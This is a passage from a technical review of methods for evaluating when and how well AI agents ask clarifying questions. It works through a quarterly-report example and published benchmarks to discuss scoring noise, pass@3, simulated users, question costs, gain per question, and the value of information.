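Suppose the agent has asked about the quarter and now has to decide whether to ask about revenue or guess. Asking always scores 0.8, while guessing scores 0.9 or −0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.4. Asking is the better decision, but guessing scores 0.1 higher in half of the episodes.

Real agents also often guess correctly. Tao and colleagues looked at 146 ambiguous steps that nine models had all reached. When a model guessed after at most three searches, it passed the step 56.5% of the time on average. When it guessed after more than three searches, it passed 51.9% of the time, and when it searched and then asked, it passed 93.4% of the time. A single success is therefore weak evidence that the agent noticed the ambiguity. We can't conclude from these figures that extra searching does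 harm, because the models chose for themselves when to ask and may have searched longest at the hardest steps.

Averaging removes luck, but slowly. The silent agent's score has a variance of 0.1875 and that of the agent that asks one question has a variance of 0.25. After $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sqrt{0.4375/n}$. The true difference is $0.4-0.25=0.15$. For this to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs

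$$n=\frac{4\times0.4375}{0.15^2}\approx 78$$

runs of each agent. Even then, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half of the time. To clear that bar in four comparisons out of five, the evaluator needs nearly 160 runs of each. A handful of runs is enough to separate the silent agent from the one that asks both questions, because their averages are 0.55 apart.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. With 400 questions per model, the difference between two accuracies near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points if the samples are independent. The trained Qwen model's 4.8-point lead over Gemini on AskBench could therefore be chance, but its 28-point gain over the untrained model is too large to be. Comparing Qwen and Gemini question by question might show whether the lead is real, using the same data.

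More runs help only if the evaluator also varies the hidden facts about what the simulated user wants, because a language model may well choose the same interpretation every time. If the silent agent always chooses the calendar quarter and gross revenue, and the simulated user always wants those, the agent scores 1 in all 78 runs.

A quicker method works when the evaluator can list the possible intents and their probabilities, as in the quarterly report. The evaluator compares the finished report with every intent that fits the user's answers, not just the simulated user's actual intent, and averages the results. If the agent asks no questions, its report matches one of four equally likely intents, so it scores 0.25 in every run, whichever intent it guessed. After one question, two intents remain and the report matches one of them, for a score of $0.5-0.1=0.4$. After both questions, only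 one intent remains and the agent scores 0.8. This method removes the luck of the guess from the score, though the agent's other mistakes will still vary from run to run.

DiscoBench scores also vary by chance because the benchmark uses a commercial search engine whose results change from day to day. Tao and colleagues therefore advise reading a model's score as an average over those changes. They recommend testing all the agents within a short period and saving the search results.

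### At least one success in three runs

HiL-Bench's pass rate, which requires only one success in three runs, is an example of *pass@3*. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each run, independently, its pass@3 is $1-(1-p)^3$. This makes an unreliable agent look much better than it would to a user who runs the task once. For the quarterly report, with fresh guesses in each run, the figures are:

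| Agent | Correct in a single run | Correct in at least one of three | Correct in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 25% | 58% | 2% |
| Always asks one question | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| Asks both questions in a third of its runs, otherwise none | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| Always asks both questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent that asks both questions in only a third of its runs still has a pass@3 of 88%. Making the facts impossible to guess, as HiL-Bench tries to do, removes the lucky successes, but an agent that asks in only half of its runs would still reach 88% on such tasks.

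Pass@3 suits work where someone can easily pick out the successful attempt, for instance by running tests on three versions of a program. With three versions of the quarterly report, the user has to say which one is right, and in doing so supplies the information the agent should have asked for. To measure how reliably an agent asks, an evaluator should report the average over single runs, as Zhao and colleagues do, or the share of tasks that the agent completes every time.

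### Good questions followed by wrong answers

An agent can ask the right question and still get the task wrong. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) studies this in dialogues about company accounts. In one, the user wants the percentage change in net sales between 2018 and 2019 but doesn't name a product category. The assistant should ask which category, learn that it is frozen kefir, and work out that sales rose from \$1.434 million to \$1.617 million, or 12.76%. An assistant that asks correctly but divides the increase by the 2019 figure gets 11.3% and fails.

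Su and Healey trained two small, older models on such dialogues, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the test, GPT-4o played the user. If the model's question meant the same as the reference question, GPT-4o gave the stored answer, and otherwise it replied "irrelevant". On the turns where the model should have asked, the results were:

| Model | Asked | Correct answer, if it asked | Asked and answered correctly |
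|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 68.1% | 28.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 71.3% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

The models quickly learned when to ask, but most of their questions didn't lead to a correct answer. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is understanding and using the user's reply. Their figures don't isolate that step, because a model that asks about the wrong thing still counts as having asked, receives the reply "irrelevant" and will probably fail. The 28.4% therefore reflects bad questions as well as bad answers. When nothing was missing and the trained models rightly answered without asking, they were correct only 38.0% and 35.7% of the time, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in reading financial tables.

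In a further experiment, Su and Healey gave Llama written reasons from GPT-4o for asking or answering at each turn, in both training and testing. These reasons practically revealed when to ask. Llama then asked on 95.6% of the turns where it should have, more than with ordinary training, but the share of these turns that ended in a correct answer fell from 19.4% to 12.2%.

DiscoBench separates the two steps more cleanly by recording whether each question was well aimed and whether the agent then passed the step. When MiniMax-M2.7 asked a question, it was well aimed 78.6% of the time, but the agent both asked well and passed the step only 60.7% of the time, so it failed the step after nearly a quarter of its well-aimed questions. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, that share was about 5%. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools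 and talk to a user, describes how such failures happen. Some agents follow the user's reply but forget a constraint in the original request. Others ask several questions in one message and then mix up the answers.

A whole-trajectory score can't show which part of the episode went wrong. Suppose a careless agent asks both questions about the quarterly report but produces a correct report only 60% of the time. It averages $0.6-0.2=0.4$, the same as an agent that asks one question, guesses the other fact, and makes no other mistakes. To tell them apart, the evaluator can run both agents again with the two facts included in the request. The careless agent will still fail 40% of the time, while the other will always succeed.

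### How the simulated user replies

The quarterly report also shows how much the scores depend on what the simulated user reveals. The table lists the average scores of three agents with three different users. The agent in the last column asks both questions whatever the first reply contains.

| Simulated user | Agent asks nothing | Agent asks only about the quarter | Agent asks both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
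| Answers only what the agent asks | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Adds the kind of revenue to its first answer | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gives no useful answer half of the time | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The agent that asks one question ranks first when the user is talkative. With an unhelpful user, asking both questions is still best, but its advantage over asking none shrinks from 0.55 to 0.11, so the evaluator will need many more runs to detect it.

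*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, with the same agent throughout. The simulated users gave more information up front, cooperated more and objected less often when something went wrong. An agent that asks too few questions can therefore still succeed with simulated users.

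Scores also depend on which model simulates the user, though studies differ on how much. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. *AppWorld-UL* reports a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across simulated users and calls its scores stable, but the same agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. A gap of that size could easily change the order of two similar agents.

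Evaluators can make the simulated user less cooperative. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025), in *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, instruct theirs to give some vague or irrelevant replies. However, they use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the user and the judge, so the model may be easier on itself than on others. Such favoritism is hard to spot. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated user was altered to give one chosen agent more favorable feedback. The change shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of quality checks tested detected it.

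*Lost in Simulation* recommends running the same agents with simulated users built on several models, which will show whether a ranking depends on one particular model. To detect a habit that all the simulated users share, such as volunteering facts, the evaluator also has to repeat at least some of the episodes with people.

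## Measuring what the questions cost the user

The penalty of 0.1 per question in the quarterly report is an assumption, and the ranking of the agents depends on it. At that penalty, the agent that asks both questions scores 0.55 higher than the silent agent. The two tie at a penalty of 0.375, and the silent agent scores higher above that. An evaluator who subtracts a penalty for the burden on the user therefore has to decide what to count as burden and test how much the ranking depends on the size of the penalty.

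### What a question takes from the user

Pu and colleagues, who built the LHAW benchmark, list three ways an agent's questions burden users. A question interrupts users, who have to switch away from other work and back. It can hold up the task until they reply. And if the agent asks too often, they lose confidence in it.

Waiting for an answer doesn't always delay an agent much. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that depend on the same person, where the agent can keep working while it waits. The person's attention is then the scarce resource, because a question about one task takes time that another task may need. A benchmark that runs one task at a time doesn't measure this effect.

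The effort of answering also varies from question to question. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. When one conversation contained more questions, the annotators found its questions more of a burden in 90.8% of judgments, but found the whole conversation more tiring in only 62.5%. When both contained the same number, they found the one whose questions were less worth asking more tiring in 73.6% of judgments. Question length in words predicted their choice little better than chance. A short question that the agent could have answered itself apparently tires people more than a long one that it needed to ask. However, the annotators only read the conversations, and people who have to answer in the middle of their own work may feel differently.

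In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, with the help of an assistant. Half of them answered two relevant questions before the assistant recommended anything. Those who answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They were also more satisfied and showed no less trust in the assistant.

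But some of the recommendations broke a requirement stated in the request. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. The figure was 60% when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. Those who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations, which is reasonable, since these followed the preferences they had just given. Still, they saved some of their time by skipping checks they should have made. An evaluator who measures only the user's minutes would count that saved time as a benefit of asking.

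Neither study measures how long people take to get back to other work after a question, and Pu and colleagues leave the burden of interruptions to future research. For now, evaluators have to choose the penalty for a question themselves rather than take it from published measurements.

### Messages, facts and rising prices

The simplest measure of burden is the number of questions. To combine it with the value of the result, the evaluator multiplies it by a penalty per question, as in the quarterly report. The evaluator can also set a budget, which lets the agent ask up to a fixed number of questions without penalty and no more after that. A third option is to increase the penalty with each question, on the assumption that a fifth interruption annoys people more than the first.

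Increasing the penalty with each question in an episode changes which agents look burdensome. Suppose the first question in an episode adds a penalty of 0.1, the second 0.2, and so on. An agent that asks two questions in each of ten episodes gets a total penalty of 3, while an agent that asks all 20 in one episode gets 21. With a flat penalty of 0.1 per question, both would get 2. It is plausible that each additional question burdens the user more, but the annotators' comparisons don't show how fast the penalty should rise.

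All these measures depend on what counts as one question. An agent can ask "Fiscal or calendar quarter, and gross or net revenue?" in one message. The table compares that message with two separate ones.

| How the evaluator charges | Two separate messages | One combined message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per message | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 per fact requested | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.06 per message and 0.04 per fact | 0.80 | 0.86 |
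| 0.1 for the first message, 0.2 for the second | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| No charge, but only one message allowed | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Counting messages favors an agent that combines its questions into one message, and a budget of one message favors it most. Some advantage is fair, because the agent interrupts the user only once. But a message that asks for ten facts would get the same penalty as a message that asks for one, although the user would have ten things to look up. A penalty based on both the number of messages and the number of facts requested seems closest to what the user experiences.

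Zhang and colleagues adjust the count in a different way. Their *user-attention cost* is

$$A=\sum_{q}\left[1+e(q)+w(q)\right]$$

where $e(q)$ measures how hard question $q$ is to read and answer, and $w(q)$ how avoidable it was. A language model scores both between 0 and 1. It marks a question as avoidable if, for example, the conversation already contains the answer or the agent could look it up. It marks a message that bundles several questions as harder to read, so bundling no longer comes free. But no message can cost more than 3 units, so a message that asks for ten facts is still cheaper than four good separate questions.

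The question count also depends on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and passes its messages on. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs models in several harnesses. In one called NullClaw, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of cases on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. Two models' question counts are therefore comparable only if both models ran in the same harness.

### Taking information out of long tasks

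Pu and colleagues study what questions achieve by starting with complete requests that models can already handle, at least in part. The requests come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real programs.

A language model splits each request into small pieces of information and rates how badly the task would go if the agent got each piece wrong and how easily the agent could guess it. The pipeline then deletes or blurs pieces, favoring those that are both important and hard to guess. For example, one request specifies sky blue spreadsheet headers and gives the exact color code. With the color deleted, the request is only to change the color of the headers. Blurred versions ask for "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color".

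In a trial on 233 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of the tasks with deletions and 19.2% of those with vague wording. Vague wording may be harder because the agent doesn't notice that anything is missing. The published benchmark uses only deletions, one or two per request, so it may be easier than requests that people phrase vaguely.

Pu and colleagues then run agents several times on each altered request, called a variant, and classify it by what happens:

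- It is *outcome-critical* if every run fails.
- It is *divergent* if some runs succeed but the runs end in different states.
- It is *benign* if every run reaches the same successful result, which means that the agents worked out the missing information themselves.

They discard variants that have become a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users, which gives an agent no reason to ask for clarification.

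The final set has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Five models, which newer ones have since replaced, attempted each variant three times with and three times without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Each cell of the table gives a model's pass@3 in percent, first without the tool and then with it, with the published gain per question in brackets.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
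|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.0 → 78.0 (0.15) | 31.8 → 38.9 (0.08) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 → 72.0 (0.16) | 31.7 → 36.5 (0.24) | 69.0 → 73.0 (0.06) |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0 → 74.0 (0.07) | 33.8 → 40.3 (0.04) | 69.0 → 91.0 (0.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.0 → 71.0 (0.17) | 29.4 → 35.3 (0.04) | 79.0 → 79.0 (0.00) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.0 → 65.0 (0.15) | 31.8 → 36.0 (0.10) | 73.0 → 72.0 (0.00) |

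On MCP-Atlas, almost all of the improvement came from the outcome-critical variants. Averaged over the five models, the pass rate on these rose from 10% to 63%. On divergent variants it rose from 65% to 73%, and on benign ones it stayed at 94%. On average, then, questions about benign variants burdened the user without raising the pass rate.

GPT-5.2 asked the most on all three benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas it averaged 1.73 questions in the runs where it asked anything, while the other models averaged between 1.05 and 1.11. Even that average understates how much GPT-5.2 asked, because it often packed several questions into one. A language-model judge found badly formed questions in 97% of the runs in which it asked, mostly for this reason. The simulated user on MCP-Atlas answered whichever parts it could, so GPT-5.2 lost nothing by bundling.

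### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues define gain per question as the improvement in the score divided by the number of questions asked. They don't specify whether they count questions per run or in total, but their figures fit the total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32.0 points on MCP-Atlas and asked 186 questions over 300 runs. Dividing gives $32.0/186=0.17$, the published value. The same calculation reproduces the values for the other four models on MCP-Atlas and for all the models on SWE-Bench Pro.

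Gemini 3 Pro's reported value on TheAgentCompany is 0.24, the highest on any benchmark, but the published asking rates imply a value of about 0.10. Pu and colleagues use the 0.24 to show that selective askers get more from each question. They may have left some runs out of the calculation, but until someone explains the difference, the 0.24 is weak evidence for that claim.

Gain per question divides by the total number of questions asked, so it depends on the size of the experiment. If Sonnet had attempted each variant six times instead of three, it would have asked about 372 questions. Its pass@3 would stay the same, so its gain per question would fall to about 0.09 with no change in its behavior. The comparison between models within MCP-Atlas is fair because they all made the same number of runs. That set has 100 variants, so one point is one variant, and Sonnet asked about six questions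 for each extra variant it passed.

Even with a better denominator, the ratio can favor an agent that rarely asks and gains little. Suppose an agent asks both questions about the quarterly report in one run out of ten and asks nothing in the others. It averages 0.2 questions per run and raises the chance of a correct report from 0.25 to 0.325, a gain of 0.375 per question. An agent that always asks both gains 0.75 from two questions, which is also 0.375 per question. If we instead subtract 0.1 from the score for each question, the first agent averages 0.305 and the second averages 0.8.

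On SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues record complete success and a checkpoint score, which is the share of a task's intermediate goals that the agent reached. With the ask tool, Sonnet's checkpoint score rose by 4.9 points and GPT-5.2's by 8.1. Sonnet asked in 11% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in 81%, so Sonnet's gain per question was five times as high (0.15 against 0.03). Yet GPT-5.2 passed 22 more variants out of 100 with the tool than without it, while Sonnet passed no more.

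Sonnet's gain may not have come from its questions. Gemini 3 Flash's checkpoint score rose by 7.0 points when it had the tool, although it asked questions in 0% of its runs. Either the scores vary that much by chance, or the tool's extra instructions, which warned that information might be missing, helped on their own. When an agent asks very few questions, dividing a gain that didn't come from them by their number makes the agent look skilled at asking.

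### A break-even price

A sounder way to compare two agents is to look at what the extra questions bought. If one agent asks $\Delta n$ more questions per run than another and its results are worth $\Delta V$ more, the two score the same when each question costs

$$c^*=\frac{\Delta V}{\Delta n}$$

Users whose time is worth more than this *break-even price* are better off with the agent that asks less.

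Pu and colleagues ran an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas that allows such a comparison. They added a note to the agent's instructions describing one of three users. The "supervisor" was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. The "standard" user was busy with other tasks but available. The "executive" was very busy, and the agent was to interrupt only if it would otherwise get something factually wrong. The last two columns below give the average checkpoint score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after subtracting a penalty for each question.

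| User in the instructions | Questions in 300 runs | Checkpoint score | Gain per question | Score at a price of 0.1 | Score at a price of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 124 | 56.0% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Standard | 241 | 63.1% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 64.9% | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The agent responded to the notes. It asked 0.99 questions per run about outcome-critical variants with the supervisor and 0.22 per run about benign variants with the executive.

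The executive's agent gains more per question than the supervisor's, but the supervisor's agent scores 8.9 points higher by asking 142 more questions. That is 0.47 extra questions per run, or about 19 points per extra question, so the two agents break even when the penalty per question is 0.19 of the value of a complete task. If the task saves the user an hour, the supervisor's agent is better for anyone who loses less than about 11 minutes to each question. It comes out ahead at the quarterly report's penalty of 0.1, but not at 0.3.

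The estimate is rough, and Pu and colleagues publish no margins of error. If the checkpoint scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the runs are independent, the difference of 8.9 points has a standard error of 3.3. The break-even value could then be between about 0.05 and 0.32, or between 3 and 19 minutes of that hour. The smaller steps in the table are even noisier. From one row to the next, an extra question appears to add 32, then 3, then 22 points. The calculation also assumes that a half-finished task is worth half as much as a finished one, and it attributes the whole difference to the questions, although the supervisor's note also included an instruction not to guess.

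Zhang and colleagues calculate a much lower break-even point for customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, their agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The questions that a limit of three would have prevented added only 1.8 points per unit of user attention, or roughly 2 to 5 points per question, since each question takes 1 to 3 units. The two figures are compatible because an agent in LHAW asks about one or two gaps that often block the whole task, whereas the questions measured here came after three others.

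### Spending a fixed budget

An evaluator who limits the number of questions doesn't have to decide how much to penalize each one. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models with limits of one, two and three questions per session. They didn't count exchanges that the service's rules require, such as checking the customer's identity.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward (from 49.4 points) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
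|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total reward under the question limits, but these percentages understate the effect of the limits because much of the reward could be earned without asking questions. Asking added roughly 14 points, and a limit of one question cut that gain in half.

The best limit on questions depended on the agent. When 3 points were deducted for each unit of attention the questions demanded, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five models with a limit of one. On telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single limit for all agents would either block some of GPT-6 Astra's good questions or allow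 GPT-4.1's poor ones. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%.

An agent with a limited number of questions also has to decide when to ask them, because asking one now may leave none for a more serious doubt later. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, work out this timing for an agent that follows vague instructions to find objects in a simulated house. At each step, the agent can ask a stronger model to choose its next move.

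Their method turns the budget into a price. Each call for help costs $r$, success is worth 1 and failure 0. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the value of being in situation $s$ is

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{-r+\sum_{s'}P_{\text{help}}(s'\mid s)\,V(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'}P_{\text{no help}}(s'\mid s)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ with or without help. Because $V(s')$ already includes the help the agent will want afterwards, the equation weighs help now against help later. A computer solves it by *dynamic programming*, which means updating the value of every situation from the values of those that can follow until nothing changes. The solution also gives the expected number of calls per run. If that exceeds the budget, Min and colleagues raise $r$ and solve again, which takes minutes and needs no new runs. They then train a model to imitate the resulting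 decisions in situations it hasn't seen.

The rule that comes out is to ask for help if

$$\Delta p>r\,\Delta M$$

where $\Delta p$ is the increase in the chance of success and $\Delta M$ is the increase in the expected number of calls over the rest of the run. Suppose $r$ is 0.2 and help now would raise the chance of success by 0.15. Judged by itself, as in the one-step rule that Dong and colleagues' agent follows, the call isn't worth its price. But if it also makes a later call unnecessary half of the time, it adds only 0.5 calls on balance. These cost 0.1, so the agent should ask.

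On the harder of two kinds of task, the agent succeeded 30.0% of the time without help and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took an average of 7.8 calls. With the trained rule, it succeeded 62.5% of the time with an average of 1.0 calls. An agent that called for help whenever the estimated difficulty passed a threshold also averaged 1.0 calls but succeeded only 42.5% of the time. Help would briefly get this agent out of a bad situation, but its next moves would put it back, and it would call again.

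Calls at random moments led to success on 47.5% of tasks, with an average of 1.1 calls. The trained rule succeeded on six more of the 40 tasks, a lead of 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11 points. This suggests that the rule's timing is better than random, but the evidence is not firm.

The stronger model in this method helps with a single move, whereas a user's answer to a clarifying question stays in the history and can be useful for the rest of the run. The method also keeps to its call budget only on average. Some runs can exceed it while others make no calls, which a user who has asked for at most one interruption may not accept.

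### The same result with fewer questions

The exact penalty for each question hardly matters when one agent gets the same results as another with fewer questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) report such a case in *Asking What Matters*. They trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to ask questions about incomplete descriptions of software bugs. A simulated user answered, and then a separate coding agent, the same in every condition, tried to fix the bug.

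| Who asked the questions | Faults repaired | Questions per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. It also repaired three more of the 250 faults in the test, a difference too small to matter in practice.

CLARITI did this mainly by choosing better subjects for its questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues first estimated which kinds of information best predict a successful repair, and error messages and other signs of what went wrong ranked highest. CLARITI devoted 26.4% of its questions to these, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Its training reward averaged four scores, which measured whether the questions avoided asking for what the description already said, differed from each other and from stock questions, were ones the user could answer, and concerned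 important information.

All four scores are averages over the questions asked, so they don't penalize a model for the number of questions, and a model could keep them high by asking very few. An early version of CLARITI, before it was trained on this reward, asked only 1.5 questions per fault, and the coding agent repaired 24.2% of the faults, hardly more than with no questions. The early version's questions were as answerable as the final version's. Vijayvargiya and colleagues could see that it was worse only because they also ran the coding agent to the end.

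Both CLARITI and GPT-5 still wasted much of the user's time. Only about 37% of their questions asked for something that the complete description contained and the incomplete one lacked. For each fault, CLARITI asked nearly two questions that brought the coding agent nothing new, and GPT-5 asked more than three. Each question also counted as one, regardless of how much it asked for. In one example, GPT-5's first question asked for the versions of three programs, the operating system and the command that builds the document.

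## Crediting questions whose value depends on one another

An evaluator can count the burden of asking a question against that question, but the question's benefit is harder to assign. If an agent needs to know both the quarter and the kind of revenue to write a correct report, and it asks about both, how much each answer adds depends on whether the agent already has the other.

### What one answer is worth

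Decision theory has a standard measure of the value of an answer, which Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace to Ronald Howard's work in 1966. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent gives to each possible intent $\theta$. If it has to deliver a result now, the best it can expect is

$$W(b)=\max_y\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,V(y,\theta)$$

where $V(y,\theta)$ is again the value of result $y$ to a user with that intent. A question $q$ can bring several answers. Answer $z$ has probability $p(z\mid q,b)$ and changes the agent's belief to $b_z$. The one-step value of information is the expected improvement:

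$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_z p(z\mid q,b)\,W(b_z)-W(b)$$

The corresponding rule is to ask $q$ if $\text{VoI}(q)$ exceeds the burden of asking it. This rule covers only one step because it assumes the agent will deliver its result right after the answer.

For the quarterly report, the first question is worth 0.25 and the second is worth 0.5, regardless of the order in which the agent asks them. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, an agent following the rule therefore asks both, which is the right choice.

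### The rule in practice

Dong and colleagues built an agent on this rule. A language model has no table of probabilities to look up, so they prompt it to estimate the probability of each possible intent. The model then suggests a few questions with a limited set of answers, predicts how users with different intents would reply to each, and estimates how each reply would change the probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking it, then repeats the process with the user's actual answer. When no question's value exceeds its penalty, the agent stops asking and acts.

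They tested the agent on four tasks: guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would choose, and buying a product from an incomplete description. A correct animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. The competing agents asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or continued until their stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several thresholds and fixed numbers, and compared their agent with whichever did best at each price. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined scores on the animal and diagnosis tasks were:

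| Price per question | Best competing agent | One-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The one-step agent won at the three lowest penalties for asking questions, without tuning. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, it scored 14.14, well above the best confidence threshold (11.49) but slightly below an agent that asked up to 20 questions every time (14.40).

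With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the best competitor asked nothing, and the one-step agent did worse. If the one-step agent's probabilities were accurate, it should do at least as well on average, because it asks only when it expects the gain to exceed the penalty. Unless the result was due to chance, the agent overestimated the value of the answers.

The animal game suggests that such overestimates can also help. If all 100 animals are equally likely, one yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.01 to the expected score. If each question deducts 0.05, a one-step agent with accurate probabilities would therefore ask nothing and score 0.01 on average. But the gain doubles with each well-chosen question, and seven are enough to identify any of the 100 animals, for a score of 0.65 after the 0.35 deduction.

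With this penalty per question, the GPT-4.1 agent asked 11.5 questions on average and guessed 74% of the animals, for a score of about 0.17 per game. It kept asking because it overestimated the value of answers. In an example game from Dong and colleagues, the model's stated confidence in its best guess was 5% after one answer, but the agent valued another question at 0.26. Even if the user can also reply "maybe", one reply can at most triple a 5% chance, a gain of 0.10. The agent's overestimates compensated for a rule that would otherwise have stopped it at the start.

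### Questions that pay only together

The quarterly report example has the same problem when the penalty for asking is higher. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3, an agent following the one-step rule doesn't ask the first question, because the answer's value is only 0.25.

| Questions asked | Chance of a correct report | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
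| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Asking both questions is best and asking only one is worst, but the rule leads the agent to ask none. This error occurs at any penalty per question between 0.25 and 0.375.

An evaluator who scores each decision with the same formula makes a similar mistake. If the agent asks about the quarter and then about revenue, the evaluator records a loss of 0.05 for the quarter question and a gain of 0.20 for the revenue question. These scores add up to 0.15, which is exactly how much better the agent did than one that asked nothing. But the revenue question scored high only because the agent already knew the quarter. An agent trained on these scores would learn to skip the quarter question, and the revenue question would then score below zero too.

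Looking further ahead corrects the sign of the quarter question's score. Once the agent knows the quarter, it can guess the kind of revenue and expect 0.5, or ask and get 0.7 after the 0.3 deduction for a question. It will ask, so the quarter question leads to 0.7, or 0.4 after its own deduction. Asking nothing leads to 0.25. Asking about the quarter was therefore right by 0.15, and asking about revenue was right by 0.20. These margins score each decision well, but they can't be used to divide the total gain between the questions. They add up to 0.35, while the total gain is 0.15, because both include the benefit of the revenue answer.

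Questions like these are *complements*: each becomes more valuable once the agent has the answer to the other. They are *substitutes* if each becomes less valuable. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define both by comparing small and large sets of information. Write $W(S)$ for the result the agent can expect when it knows the answers to the questions in the set $S$. The questions are substitutes if, for every set $S$ contained in a larger set $T$ and every question $q$ outside $T$,

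$$W(S\cup\{q\})-W(S)\ \ge\ W(T\cup\{q\})-W(T)$$

They are complements if the inequality always points the other way.

In Chen and Waggoner's simplest example of complements, someone has to guess a bit that is 0 if two coin flips match and 1 if they differ. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. A one-step agent wouldn't ask to see the first coin if asking carried even a small penalty.

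HiL-Bench is designed so that, in a task with four gaps, the first three answers barely raise the chance of passing and the fourth accounts for nearly all of the increase.

Whether two questions are complements usually depends on both the facts and how the evaluator values the result. Suppose the user could still use half of the quarterly report, so each correct choice is worth 0.5. The agent then expects 0.5 with no answers, 0.75 with one and 1 with both. Each answer adds 0.25 whatever the agent already knows, so the one-step rule gives the right advice whatever the penalty for asking. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, under which the relation has to hold in every decision problem. Few pairs of questions about a real task are likely to meet it.

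This may partly explain why short-sighted agents can do well in tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, also assumes that it will act immediately after one answer. On ADAPT, a test of household planning, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. Meeting one household preference is usually worth something even if the agent gets another wrong, whereas a report with the right quarter and the wrong revenue is useless.

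### Two questions about the same fact

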